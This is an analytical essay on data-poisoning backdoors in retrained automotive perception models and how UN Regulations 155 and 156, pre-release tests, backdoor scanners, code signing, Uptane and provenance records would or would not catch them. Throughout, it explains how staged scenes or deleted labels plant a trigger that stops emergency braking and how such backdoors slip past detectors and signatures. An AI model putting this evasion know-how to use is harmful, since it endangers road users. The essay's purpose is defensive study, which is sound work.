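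The maker could also conclude that it needs an extension. The weights influence whether the car brakes, and the technical service got its test results with different weights, so under 7.1.1.9 those results may no longer apply to the vehicle. Paragraph 8 of Regulation 156 sets out the extension procedure for approvals under that Regulation, and other UN Regulations generally have a similar one. The maker notifies the authority, which either accepts that the modified vehicle still complies or requires a further test report from the technical service. The authority then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. If it grants an extension, the maker changes the R152SWIN.

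An extension takes time and test-track work, and the maker may need more than one, because the same model may feed functions approved under other Regulations. If the procedure took ten weeks, a maker that retrains every month would have finished two more models before the first one reached the cars. The procedure would also delay a corrected model meant to remove a known backdoor. The benefit is limited, because the technical service would probably repeat the standard braking tests with a target that doesn't have the marking, and the poisoned model would pass.

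Extensions are also poorly suited to cars that customers already own, because an approval traditionally shows that a vehicle complied when the maker put it on the market. Zastrow distinguished type-approval law from registration law, and called for harmonised national or regional rules that would permit approval-relevant updates after registration. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an action plan from a UN workshop in November 2025 includes a numbering system for extensions that result from software updates and a review of how updates affect existing approvals. The numbering was still unresolved in May 2026.

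In the example, production ends in June 2028, and a maker that stops building a type must tell the authority. It is not obvious how the maker would extend the approval for a model released after that. Under the pending proposal for Regulation 152 and the others, production would not count as definitively discontinued if the maker later obtains extensions for software updates to registered vehicles. The maker could also apply for separate approvals for registered and new cars, for instance after a hardware change on the production line, without repeating tests unnecessarily. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands raised concerns about discontinued vehicles and multiple approvals.

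In the running example, an extension seems the better reading of the text unless the maker has repeated the approval tests with the new weights. If it has, and the car brakes as it did before, "no effect" is a reasonable answer, because the maker has evidence that the earlier results still hold. Good scores on recorded clips would not be enough, since the approval concerns the braking of a whole car. A maker that retrains often would benefit from agreeing with the authority beforehand which tests it will repeat for a routine release and what result would require an extension.

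Wording that WP.29 adopted for Annex 7 in November 2025 will probably make "no effect" harder to justify without such tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025), the maker must give the technical service enough information to identify all hardware and software that influences performance under the relevant Regulation, and this information goes into the test report. The perception model influences emergency braking, so once Regulation 152 includes this wording, the test report should identify the version tested. Anyone who compares the report with the car will then see that the maker has since replaced the model.

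### Why a hidden behaviour leaves nothing to record

Regulation 156 covers unintended changes as well as intended ones. The maker has to determine whether an update *will* affect an approved system, and the poisoned model does affect emergency braking, even though the maker didn't intend it to. But the maker can only record effects it knows about. For ordinary software it starts from a list of changes its engineers made on purpose, but new weights come with no such list, so it is likely to start from the aim of the retraining and the test results.

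Suppose the maker retrained the model to detect motorcycles better in rain. It could fill in the assessment honestly and still get the main answers wrong:

| Paragraph | What the maker records | What is true of the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1.1.5, interdependencies | Emergency braking uses the model's detections | Correct, and this is how the error reaches the brakes |
| 7.1.1.8, approved systems | Sensors, speeds and braking strategy unchanged | The braking function does not respond to cars with the marking |
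| 7.1.1.9, functions and test results | No new function; the approval tests give the same results | The marking switches detection off, which it did not do at approval |
| 7.1.1.10, safe operation | No other system affected; motorcycle detection improved | Other functions that use the detections may also overlook marked cars |
| 7.1.2.5, purpose | Better detection of motorcycles in rain | Correct, but incomplete |

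An assessment like this can also miss a malicious change to ordinary program code, but a suspicious reviewer could compare the old and new code and ask what each changed line is for. Comparing two sets of weights would show millions of slightly different numbers, and no engineer could say what most of them are for. Nobody chose them individually, so the reviewer would have no stated intention to check them against.

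The maker could make the record more useful by adding the data team's notes on the release, including any changes to the retraining process and any unexplained patterns. The notes would give the authority a reason to sample one release rather than another, which a description of better motorcycle detection does not, though they would not reveal the backdoor. Paragraph 7.1.2 doesn't require these entries, so an auditor would have to ask for them.

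### The UN guidance on AI updates

In a document separate from Regulations 155 and 156, WP.29 recommends that updates from AI functionality "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). It also recommends that makers validate and assess AI systems before deployment.

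The document uses the word "shall" but isn't binding. It began as a draft resolution, which OICA and the engineering association SAE International wanted WP.29 to adopt formally. In January 2024 the working party on automated and connected vehicles renamed it a "guidance document" to reflect its level of maturity. Canada and the European Commission then argued that it needed no endorsement, because it would have to keep up with technical progress. WP.29 adopted it in June 2024 with the word "considerations" in its title instead of "resolution" or "guidance". An authority can use the document to explain why it expects a notification, but could hardly refuse an approval because a manufacturer ignored it.

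The recommendation is also vague. "Resuming certification" could mean a new approval, an extension or only another review by the authority, and the cost to the maker would differ greatly between them. Deciding when a retrained network has changed "significantly" is even harder.

Measuring how much the weights changed would not show whether the retrained model needs a new approval. Two training runs on the same clips can produce very different weights but almost the same behaviour, and a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights.

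A maker could compare detections instead. Suppose it runs the old and new models on 50,000 labelled vehicles. The new model finds 600 that the old one missed and misses 100 that the old one found, so the result changes for 700 vehicles:

$$\frac{700}{50{,}000} = 0.014 = 1.4\%$$

Although this release detects 500 more vehicles overall, it would go back to the authority with a threshold of 1%, but not with a threshold of 2%. None of the 50,000 vehicles has the marking, so the poisoned model could produce exactly the same figures, and no threshold on this comparison would distinguish the two models.

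A clearer criterion would be to treat a change as significant if the car no longer passed the approval tests, or passed them by a smaller margin than before. Makers could check this easily and authorities could verify it, but it would not cover any situation outside the tests, including the marked car.

A better definition would cover any realistic situation in which the approved function used to work and now does not. Nobody can test all such situations before a release, so the approval tests would still be the minimum evidence. But under this definition, once someone discovered the backdoor, the maker could no longer cite unchanged average scores to call the update insignificant. It would have to correct its earlier assessment and go back to the authority.

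## Testing the retrained model before release

A maker can report a backdoor to the authority only if its own tests reveal one, and neither Regulation specifies which tests to run. Paragraph 7.1.3.3 of Regulation 156, as reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires the maker to demonstrate that its processes to "verify and validate software functionality and code" are appropriate. Verification checks software against its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its purpose. An auditor can point to the word "functionality", because the maker has to test what the new weights do even if the code that runs the network has not changed.

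Paragraph 7.1.2.5(i) requires the maker to record confirmation that each update passed verification and validation. A single line in the file could satisfy this, whatever the tests were. The 01 series of amendments probably did not change either paragraph, since the summary in GlobalAutoRegs mentions only the provisions on RXSWINs.

Under paragraph 7.3.6 of Regulation 155, the maker must test its security measures before type approval, and the authority must refuse approval if that testing was not "appropriate and sufficient". *A Global Survey of Standardization and Industry Practices of Automotive Cybersecurity*, by Roberts, Marksteiner and colleagues, calls such testing a key activity for measuring how effective risk management is. The requirement covers only the security measures. If the maker's risk assessment relies on comparing labels with radar data, the maker has to show that the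 comparison catches manipulated clips. The car in the running example already has type approval, so a retrained model would bring the authority back under Regulation 155 only if it affected the required documentation or the car's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. The maker has to notify the authority of such a change under paragraph 8.1.

ISO 24089 adds a formal step at which someone can stop a release. The contents list from DIN, the German standards body, includes clauses on verifying and validating the update package (8.3.3) and approving it for release (8.3.4). The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), defines software as programs and associated data, so it covers a package of weights. The draft does not prescribe specific technologies or solutions. It defines compatibility as the ability of software to run on the vehicle's systems without conflicts, which a poisoned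 model can meet. An April 2026 proposal for the UN's guidance on Regulation 156 refers to ISO 24089 for support, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but that guidance is not mandatory. None of these documents sets a test for poisoning, so the maker has to choose one.

### Why a good score proves little

Engineers often summarise a detector's performance by its recall, the share of real vehicles that it finds. Suppose the maker tests the new model on 100,000 scenes with one vehicle each, and the model finds 99,000 of them, a recall of 99%. Another 100,000 scenes would give a slightly different figure. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random variation, is

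$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0003 = 0.03\ \text{percentage points}$$

If marked vehicles were as common in the test scenes as in the training set, at 0.01%, there would be ten of them. Missing all ten would lower recall by

$$\frac{10}{100{,}000} = 0.0001 = 0.01\ \text{percentage points}$$

This drop is a third of the standard error, so the maker could not distinguish it from chance. The maker would need about four million scenes for a drop this size to reach two standard errors.

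Even this calculation assumes that the test labels are correct. If the test scenes come from the same fleet pool as the training clips, they probably went through the same labelling, so the ten marked vehicles would have no boxes there either. The scoring software would then count the poisoned model's misses as correct. If a clean model detected the ten vehicles, the software would count those detections as false, so the poisoned model would score slightly better.

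Scenes from an independent source, such as the maker's own test cars with labels from a different contractor, avoid this problem but may never contain the trigger. If one vehicle in a million had the marking, the chance of finding one in 100,000 scenes would be just under 10%. An attacker can make that chance much smaller by picking an unusual marking. Simulation doesn't help by itself, because somebody still has to decide which markings to put on the simulated cars.

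The maker could instead use its 100,000 images to test 500 markings, pasting each onto 200 vehicles. A model with 99% recall should miss about two of the 200 if the marking is harmless, but about 180 if it triggers a backdoor that works 90% of the time. If the maker investigated every marking with ten or more misses, it would get a false alarm in about one release in 50. The test is very sensitive, but only to markings that somebody has included, and a pasted copy may not look enough like the real marking.

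### Comparing the old and new models

To find out which vehicles the new model has stopped detecting, engineers run the old and new models on the same scenes, match their boxes and list the vehicles that only one model found. In the 100,000 scenes, at the rates of change assumed earlier, the new model would find 1,200 vehicles that the old one missed and miss 200 that the old one found. The difference in recall is no more informative than the recall itself, because with 1,400 changed results, chance moves it by about 37 vehicles, and ten marked cars would be too few to notice.

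The list of newly missed vehicles is much more useful. If the test scenes included the ten marked cars, the list would have about 210 entries, which one person could review in half a day. Ten cars with the same sticker should be fairly easy to spot. But the scoring software must keep detections that have no matching label, or the ten cars would drop off the list.

The maker should also run this comparison on the training clips, because the attacker had to put the manipulated material there. The comparison doesn't need correct labels, since it checks the two models against each other. At the same rate of change and with one vehicle per clip, the new model would miss, across the two million clips, about 4,000 ordinary vehicles that the old one finds, plus the 200 marked ones. Roughly one in 20 of the images to review would show the marking. At a minute per image, the review would take 70 hours,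 which is reasonable for a release that controls braking. The comparison also needs only modest computing power, because running a model takes far less than training it.

The comparison works only if the old model was trained on clean data and recognises marked vehicles. If the manipulated clips were already in the archive when the maker trained the old model, both models may miss the marked cars and the list will not show them. The maker should therefore keep some much older models for comparison. A staged scene may also defeat the check if the attacker chose a marking that confuses the maker's automatic labelling, since that marking may well confuse the old perception model too.

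No published evaluation appears to report detection and false-alarm rates for this comparison on object detectors, so a manufacturer would have to measure them by planting backdoors in its own models.

### Searching for triggers

A trigger search starts from the wrong behaviour and looks for a pattern that causes it:

1. The software pastes a patch of random pixels onto vehicles in clean images and runs the model on them.
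2. It calculates how each pixel would have to change to bring the model closer to a chosen error, such as reporting no vehicle.
3. It adjusts the patch and repeats these steps many times.
4. If a small patch ends up causing the error in most images, the software flags the model.

Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, looks for a patch for each class that makes the model assign other images to that class. It flags a patch that is unusually small compared with the others as a possible backdoor trigger. The analyst needs clean images, access to the model's calculations and a reasonable guess about the form of the trigger. The search also takes a lot of computation. For a detector with ten classes, a complete search covers 100 cases, 90 in which the detector mistakes one class for another and ten in which it misses a class altogether. A manufacturer worried mainly about missed vehicles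 could search only a few of these.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Trigger search did much worse in a more recent test on object detectors. For *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 216 detectors with backdoors and 72 without, using two public image collections and two common designs, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. ODSCAN, a trigger search made for object detectors, classified all 288 as clean, even when the number of search steps was raised from 30 to 100.

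The choice of attacks explains much of that failure. A single trigger affected every object in the scene, whereas ODSCAN assumes that a local trigger turns one particular class into another. ODSCAN also searches for single-colour patches, which cannot reproduce a chessboard pattern. It might do better on the marking in the running example, which affects only the vehicle that carries it.

Wang and colleagues tested another 360 models, some with narrower attacks, including one that makes objects of a chosen class disappear. They report AUROC, the chance that a check gives a backdoored model a more suspicious score than a clean one. ODSCAN averaged 0.58, while guessing would give 0.50. I would not expect a clean result at that level to give a maker much assurance.

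A search for backdoors may raise a false alarm by finding a working patch in a model that nobody has poisoned. Reese and colleagues found that networks often develop weaknesses similar to backdoors on their own, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) also names unusual but harmless features as a source of false alarms in Neural Cleanse. A carmaker should fix accidental weaknesses too, because a sticker that stops the model from detecting cars is dangerous even if nobody planted the weakness.

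An attacker can evade a patch search with a trigger that no patch can reproduce, such as a particular arrangement of several objects or a manoeuvre that lasts many frames.

### Examining intermediate results and weights

Some checks look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the network even when the trigger is absent. The analyst runs the model on clean scenes, records its intermediate values (activations, or the provisional detections derived from them) and compares them with what a clean model should produce. The analyst doesn't have to guess the trigger, and the check takes little more computation than running the model on a few hundred images.

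Wang and colleagues tested two checks of this general kind. One, MIA, works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, in which one part proposes regions and another classifies them. It flags a model if the outputs of the two parts are too inconsistent. The other, DistScan, is the researchers' own method. A detector first produces many provisional boxes and then removes the duplicates. DistScan compares each class's share of the provisional boxes with its share of the training labels and flags the model if the gap exceeds a threshold.

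The table gives the share of backdoored models each check found, then its false-alarm rate on clean models. The ranges cover the different datasets and designs.

| Effect of the trigger | DistScan | MIA (Faster R-CNN only) | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects disappear | 89–100%; 0–6% | 56–78%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
| Objects change class | 83–100%; 0% | 83–89%; 17–67% | 0%; 0% |
| False objects appear | 83–100%; 0% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% |

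A maker should expect worse results than the impressive ones reported for DistScan. For the main results, the researchers chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they were testing. They assumed an attacker who controls the training process, and they kept only backdoors that almost completely disabled detection when the trigger was present. Each combination of dataset and design had only 18 clean models, so even a result of no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. At that rate, a maker with monthly releases would have nearly two false alarms a year.

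DistScan would probably perform poorly on the running example. The 200 missing boxes change the number of labelled vehicles by about 0.01%, and routinely adding more motorcycle clips would shift the class shares far more. On the 360 additional models, DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87, which is good for research but leaves much overlap between the scores of clean and poisoned models.

Unlike an outside inspector, the maker holds the weights from before and after each retraining. A statistical test on the differences might reveal signs of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes such a test for language models. The test flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two of six clean models, which the researchers had trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). After they rescaled the weight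 changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still found all the backdoored models in that run.

This approach would suit fleet retraining if it worked on perception models, but that is uncertain. Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another, and that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex networks. A maker would also need several releases it had good reason to consider clean, and have to recalibrate the test whenever it changed its training settings.

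Attackers can defeat these checks by spreading the backdoor's effects. MIA failed on some attacks because they corrupted both parts of the detector, so the two parts still agreed. An attacker who controls training could also penalise unusual internal values while the model learns, but one who only supplies clips cannot do this directly.

### Retraining without suspect sources

Reese and colleagues' programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from outsiders and cannot see the training data. A carmaker has the clips, labels and training software, so it can test whether a particular data source caused a change in behaviour.

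If the maker suspects one labelling contractor, it can remove that contractor's clips, go back to weights that predate them and train a second model with the same settings. It then runs both models on the removed clips and lists the vehicles that only the second model finds. If the contractor left out the boxes around the 200 marked cars, most of those cars should be on the list. Removing any large group of clips will change some results, so the maker should also train a control model with an equally large random group of clips removed. Testing each suspect source takes a full training run, and the control takes another.

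The method assumes that the maker can trace each clip to its source and that most of the manipulated clips came from one source. If fifty cars each supplied four manipulated clips, removing a random tenth of the fleet would remove only about 20 of the 200, and the backdoor would probably survive.

To detect an attack spread over many cars, the maker could instead divide the clips into ten groups by car and train a separate model on each. Training all ten would take about as much computing as one full training run. Each group would contain about 20 manipulated clips. If a backdoor needs a minimum number of examples, 20 may be too few, in which case the ten models would find marked vehicles that the release candidate misses. If the backdoor depends on the share of manipulated clips instead, dividing them would not help, because each group would still be 0.01% manipulated. The ten models would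 also be less accurate than the candidate, so the maker would have to review many harmless disagreements.

Detection and false-alarm rates for this kind of retraining on object detectors do not appear to have been published either. This retraining is still the best way to confirm a suspicion, because it can link the wrong behaviour to particular clips.

If the maker confirms a backdoor, it should discard the model. In the lane-detection experiments, further training on clean data removed only a small part of the backdoor, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Retraining from older weights, without the manipulated clips, is slower but much safer.

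### A release rule

A maker could release a retrained model only if it meets four conditions:

1. On independent test scenes, labelled by people who did not label the training clips, its recall is no more than 0.1 percentage points below that of the model in the approved vehicle.
2. A person has reviewed the vehicles that the previous model found and the new one missed, in both the test scenes and the training clips, and no three of them share an unexplained marking or other feature.
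3. No marking in the pasting test causes ten or more misses among 200 vehicles. The markings come from the review, from published attacks and from a random selection of new clips.
4. A trigger search for disappearing vehicles and one check of internal values give results within the range of earlier releases, or the maker has found a harmless explanation.

If the model fails any condition, the data and security teams investigate before anyone signs it. Passing the fourth condition should never excuse failing the second, because trigger search has performed poorly on detectors. The 0.1-point limit is a judgement, set at roughly twice the random variation in the difference between two models.

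The maker should test the rule on planted backdoors before relying on it. If the maker trained 20 poisoned models with different markings and the rule stopped all 20, it could be 95% confident that the rule stops at least 86% of backdoors like those. The maker could show this result to the authority as evidence that its processes are appropriate under paragraph 7.1.3.3, and attach the results for each release to the confirmation under 7.1.2.5(i).

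In the running example, the rule would probably stop the model if an annotator had left out the boxes, because the previous model would still detect the marked cars and they would appear in the review. The rule would be much less likely to stop a staged attack with a marking that the previous model also overlooks, since those cars would not appear in the review and the pasting test would include the marking only by chance. It could also miss triggers that consist of a manoeuvre or an arrangement of objects. An employee who can edit both the training labels and the independent test set could get around the first condition, and also the second if they review the newly missed vehicles.

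## What signing the update proves

Once a retrained model has passed the maker's tests, the maker signs it and the cars install it. A car cannot repeat those tests, so whether it installs the model depends almost entirely on the signature.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the chance that an altered file matches by accident is about one in $10^{77}$. An engineer can therefore check whether a large model file has changed by recomputing its hash and comparing it with the original hash.

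A hash alone doesn't show where a file came from, because an attacker who replaces the file can also compute a new hash. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and puts the matching public key in every car. To release a package $P$, the maker computes its hash $H(P)$ and uses the private key to produce a signature $s$:

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, H(P))$$

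The car receives the signature and a package $P'$, which ought to be $P$. It computes the hash of $P'$ itself and checks it against the signature with the public key:

$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, H(P'),\, s)$$

The check succeeds only if $P'$ has the same hash as the package the maker signed and $s$ came from the matching private key. Someone who extracts the public key from a car cannot use it to produce signatures.

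A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with access to the private key approved exactly these bytes. The key may have been stolen, and the person who used it may not have known what the bytes do. The training clips are not an input to the calculation. If the maker in the running example trained one model on all two million clips and another without the 200 manipulated ones, it would get two files with different hashes. The hashes would not show which model was trained on the manipulated clips, and the maker could sign either file.

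In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) likewise note that a dishonest party can sign a backdoored language model file "just as validly" as an honest one. They add that publishers sign the full-precision weights, but many people run a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits and often comes from somebody else. Carmakers similarly convert a trained network to the format of the car's computer. If they test the model before the conversion and sign it afterwards, the signature covers a file that nobody has tested.

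The maker can test the converted file, or have a second team repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Repeating it exactly is difficult. Liu and Tsai found no record of the publisher's build environment in any of the 198 popular model repositories they examined. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After the researchers supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing quantisation recipe, seven of the eight files they targeted came out identical. A carmaker runs its own conversion, so it can record these settings. But if the original weights were poisoned, a faithful conversion will produce a poisoned model and the hashes will still match.

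### The security paragraphs of Regulation 156

Regulation 156 covers update security mainly in three paragraphs. Under 7.1.3.1, in the English text on Glama, the manufacturer must show how it protects updates to "reasonably prevent manipulation before the update process is initiated". Under 7.1.3.2, it must protect the update process itself, "including development of the update delivery system". For the vehicle, 7.2.1.1 requires that the authenticity and integrity of updates be protected to reasonably prevent compromised or invalid updates.

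The *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), from the Indian vehicle-testing centre ICAT, is a useful guide to these paragraphs. AIS 190 is India's counterpart to Regulation 156, and the manual draws on the UN's interpretation document for the Regulation. The manual is only guidance, and a European authority could interpret the paragraphs differently.

Signing meets most of what 7.2.1.1 requires. ICAT expects the vehicle to validate an update's authenticity and integrity, and gives signing as an example. The poisoned model is authentic, because it comes from the maker, and intact, because nobody has altered it since. The update also passes the vehicle's own checks, so it is "valid" as ICAT uses the word.

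Paragraph 7.1.3.2 also offers little protection against a poisoned model. According to ICAT, it is meant to stop anyone from sending unauthorised updates through the delivery mechanism, but the maker has authorised the poisoned model. "Development" here means designing security into the delivery system, so it doesn't cover developing the perception model.

The remaining provision, 7.1.3.1, imposes a duty to prevent manipulation "before" the update process starts, but it doesn't specify when that duty begins. In the running example, customers' cars record clips in January 2027, and the maker trains the model on them in April and releases the package in June. The duty could begin at any of these points.

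### How far back "before" reaches

The case for starting protection at the finished package rests mostly on definitions. The paragraph protects "software updates", UNECE's text defines an update as a package, and no package existed in April. ICAT defines manipulation as changes to, or interference in, the update's software code that its originator has not authorised. On this argument, the weights were not manipulated, because the maker is the originator and approved them.

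ICAT's explanation of another paragraph supports this reading. According to it, integrity validation data should let a skilled person verify that nobody has manipulated the software. A hash reveals only changes made after it was computed, so "manipulation" in that passage can hardly include poisoned training clips. The drafters also mentioned development explicitly in 7.1.3.2, where they wanted it covered, but not in 7.1.3.1.

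But if the duty in 7.1.3.1 began at the finished package, a maker would not have to prevent someone from swapping the weights on the training server just before packaging. Weights are software under the Regulation, so that swap would be an unauthorized change to the software. ICAT also says the three paragraphs together are meant to secure the whole system "from creation through delivery to execution", and for a neural network, creation is training. The manual extends 7.1.3.1 to updates from suppliers, which exist before the maker packages anything.

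It is less clear whether this also protects the clips and labels on the server. ICAT's definition includes "interference" as well as changes, and an employee who deletes boxes to alter the weights is arguably interfering with the code, if indirectly. The employee may have permission to edit labels, but the maker has not authorised edits meant to make the model miss objects. A maker could reply that labels are not code, which is a reasonable reading of the wording alone.

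Applying 7.1.3.1 to the recording car requires a further argument, and the best one comes from the word "reasonably". ICAT's test for 7.1.3.1 is whether the maker can show by argument and evidence that its process is sufficient to meet the threat. A process that begins at the data centre doesn't meet a threat that enters through the cars. However, the test applies to protection against manipulation, so the threat must first count as manipulation. When a car that hasn't been tampered with films a staged scene, nobody changes any code, and the maker has agreed to use the recording. An owner who tampers with the recording software does change code, but it is the car's code, not the future update's.

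The most convincing reading is that 7.1.3.1 covers the training run, including the clips and labels once the maker has stored them, but not what happens on the road. This gives the words about creation some effect without requiring the maker to control what stickers other people put on their cars. The same boundary would suit entry 12.3 in Annex 5 of Regulation 155, which concerns software manipulated before an update process that is itself intact. Staged scenes are then left to the risk assessment under Regulation 155 and the testing that 7.1.3.3 requires. A maker that prefers to apply 7.1.3.1 only from the finished package onward should say so in its SUMS documents so that the authority can object.

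### What an update framework withstands

With one signing key on one server, anybody who took over the server could send any software to every car. Uptane, an open framework for securing vehicle updates, assumes that such break-ins will happen and tries to limit the damage. Version 2.1.0 of its standard divides the work between two servers. The Image repository holds the packages and signed records of their hashes and sizes. The Director repository has access to an inventory of vehicles and signs instructions about what each of them should install. A perception update would go through these steps:

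1. The maker, or a supplier with delegated signing rights, adds the package and its signed hash to the Image repository.
2. The repository signs a list of the records that belong together, and a time-stamped statement of which list is the newest.
3. The Director looks up a car's hardware and software and signs an instruction that contains the hash of the right package.
4. The car's main update computer checks the signatures from both repositories and installs the package only if the hashes agree.

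Different keys sign the different records, and a root key can revoke and replace the others if somebody steals one.

An attacker on the network can block or delay an update, but any package they alter will fail the hash check. An attacker who controls the Director and its keys can't introduce new software, but can send a car any packages the maker has signed, including packages that don't work together. An attacker who controls only the Image repository can add a malicious package, but the Director won't instruct any car to install it. The standard assumes that nobody controls both.

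*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) lists, among other work, a symbolic proof of Uptane 2.0, in which the analyst models the protocol mathematically and checks it against an attacker who can interfere with its messages. Such a proof covers how packages and keys move around, but not whether the model in the package recognises a marked car.

The Uptane standard excludes malware inside a trusted package from its scope, along with compromise of the supply chain, such as the system that builds the software. Poisoned training data belongs in the same category. Uptane is meant to force an attacker to compromise at least two parts of the update system, but the person who staged the January scenes hasn't compromised any. The package reaches the Image repository with the correct hash, and the Director correctly assigns it to the fleet.

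An extension called Scudo covers some earlier steps in the supply chain. In *Scudo*, Moore, Sirish and Delong (2022) motivate it with the attack on the software company SolarWinds. Attackers compromised a build server, and in spring 2020 the company sent its customers a routine update that contained malware. The malware affected more than 100 companies and nine government agencies, and nobody reported it until December.

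Scudo uses in-toto, a framework in which the owner of a supply chain signs a plan that lists the permitted steps and who may carry them out. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. The car checks these records against the plan before it installs the update. If the car's computers are too weak for this, the repository can check the records and sign a summary, though Moore and colleagues regard that as a stop-gap because it makes the repository a single point of failure. Uptane's community accepted Scudo, according to *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution* (DeLong and Sirish, 2023), but the Uptane standard does not require it.

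A carmaker could include labelling and training among the signed steps. The car would then refuse a model trained on labels other than those the labelling team had signed. It would still accept a model trained on incorrect labels if the team had signed them.

### Extending the chain back to the recording

A provenance record is a signed account of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. In principle, a manufacturer could link these records in a chain from the camera to the installed update.

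The chain would start with the car signing each clip. The C2PA standard, described in *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), could serve as a model. It attaches signed statements to photographs and videos about their origin and later edits. If the maker's server blurs faces after the upload, it could sign an entry in the edit history that links the hash of the original clip to the hash of the blurred one.

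However, signing clips in the car creates a privacy problem. If every car has its own key, the signature identifies the car, and a maker like BMW, which deletes vehicle identification numbers on arrival, would presumably have to delete the signature too. Sharing one key across all cars would avoid this, but an owner who extracted it could sign any number of forged clips. As a workable compromise, the server could check each car's signature on arrival and replace it with a signed receipt that contains only a pseudonym. Anyone who later relies on the receipt would have to trust that server.

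Next comes a dataset manifest, a signed list of the hashes of every clip and label in the training set. With 32 bytes per hash, the manifest for two million clips and their labels would take up

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \times 32\ \text{bytes} = 128\ \text{MB}$$

which is trivial to store. Computing the hashes takes longer. If the average clip were 500 MB, one machine that reads 1 GB per second would need almost 12 days, and a hundred machines just under three hours. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating datasets and models, concentrates on hash computation because of the scale of these files.

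An employee who could rewrite the manifest after training could hide which labels the model had learned from. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) therefore suggests recording the training data's hashes in an append-only log before training starts. If someone had already manipulated the labels, the log would preserve the evidence against them, but it would not identify the labels as wrong.

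A manifest of training clips doesn't prove that the maker trained the model on them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed statements about a training run's data, code, software environment and settings, tied to the hash of the resulting model. A gate checks these statements and admits, quarantines or blocks the model. Tan et al. warn that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors, and they have not yet reported results from using the gate.

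A signed statement can be false, so Spoczynski and colleagues add trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a report of what it ran. Their framework, Atlas, addresses attempts to get a legitimate signature for a tampered model, which is very close to the worry about fleet retraining. The possible attackers they consider are cloud providers, the hubs that distribute models, and the companies that produce the data or models. They do not include a stranger who puts a sticker where the fleet's cameras will see it. The researchers tried the prototype on two small language models, and cite other work in which trusted hardware slowed the fine-tuning of larger ones by less than 10%. The slowdown could be quite different for a perception network trained on video.

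The connection between data and weights remains the hardest one to prove. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that current approaches lack an efficient way to cryptographically bind claims about training data to the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes mathematical proofs of which data batches a training run used, so that an outsider could check the run without seeing the data. This could let a carmaker reassure an authority without handing over customers' videos. However, the work concerns language models, and the proof would not show whether a batch had been poisoned.

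The table assumes that each link works perfectly. The last column lists the manipulations that can still pass it.

| Link | What it proves | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Clip signed in the car | A car with a genuine key sent this clip, and nobody has changed it since | Staged scenes; false pictures shown to the camera |
| Signed labels | This annotator's account or this version of the labelling software produced the labels | A dishonest annotator; software that overlooks the marking |
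| Dataset manifest | The training set consists of exactly these clips and labels | Anything manipulated before the signing, including by an authorised employee |
| Attested training run | This code and this manifest produced these weights | Everything already in the manifest |
| Conversion record | The file for the car came from these weights, with these settings | Poisoned weights |
| Signed package | Somebody with the private key approved exactly these bytes | Data poisoned by any route |
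| Uptane check in the car | Both repositories list this package for this car | Data poisoned by any route |

The conversion record should also include the hashes of any clips the maker uses to calibrate the conversion. These hashes show which clips the maker used but not that the clips are harmless, a point Liu and Tsai make about calibration data for language models.

Together, the links would make it much harder for an intruder on the maker's servers to alter the data or the model undetected. Changing a clip after the upload would invalidate the car's signature, changing a label would invalidate the annotator's, and swapping the weights would break their link to the training run. An employee with permission to edit labels could still change one before the manifest is final, but would leave a signed record, as would the dishonest annotator.

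### A staged scene with perfect records

Suppose the maker has built all of this before January 2027, when the attacker stages the scenes with a marking that the automatic labelling software misses. Fifty customers' cars record four clips each. Their cameras and software work correctly, so each car signs accurate recordings of what was on the road.

The server verifies the 200 signatures and issues its receipts. The approved version of the labelling software draws no boxes around the marked cars and signs the labels. In April the maker signs the manifest, enters its hash in the log and trains the model on trusted hardware, which correctly reports the code and data used. The old perception model also misses the marked cars, so comparing the two models before release does not reveal the problem. In June the maker converts and signs the new model, both Uptane repositories list it, and 500,000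 cars check everything and install it. Every signature in the chain is valid and every signed statement is true.

Stricter signing would not catch false labels, because a signature does not verify that a label matches the scene. Comparing the labels with radar data could catch them, though it would not stop a clean-label attack. The comparison would be more reliable if the car signed its radar data together with the video, because an employee who deleted bounding boxes could not also delete the radar echoes unnoticed.

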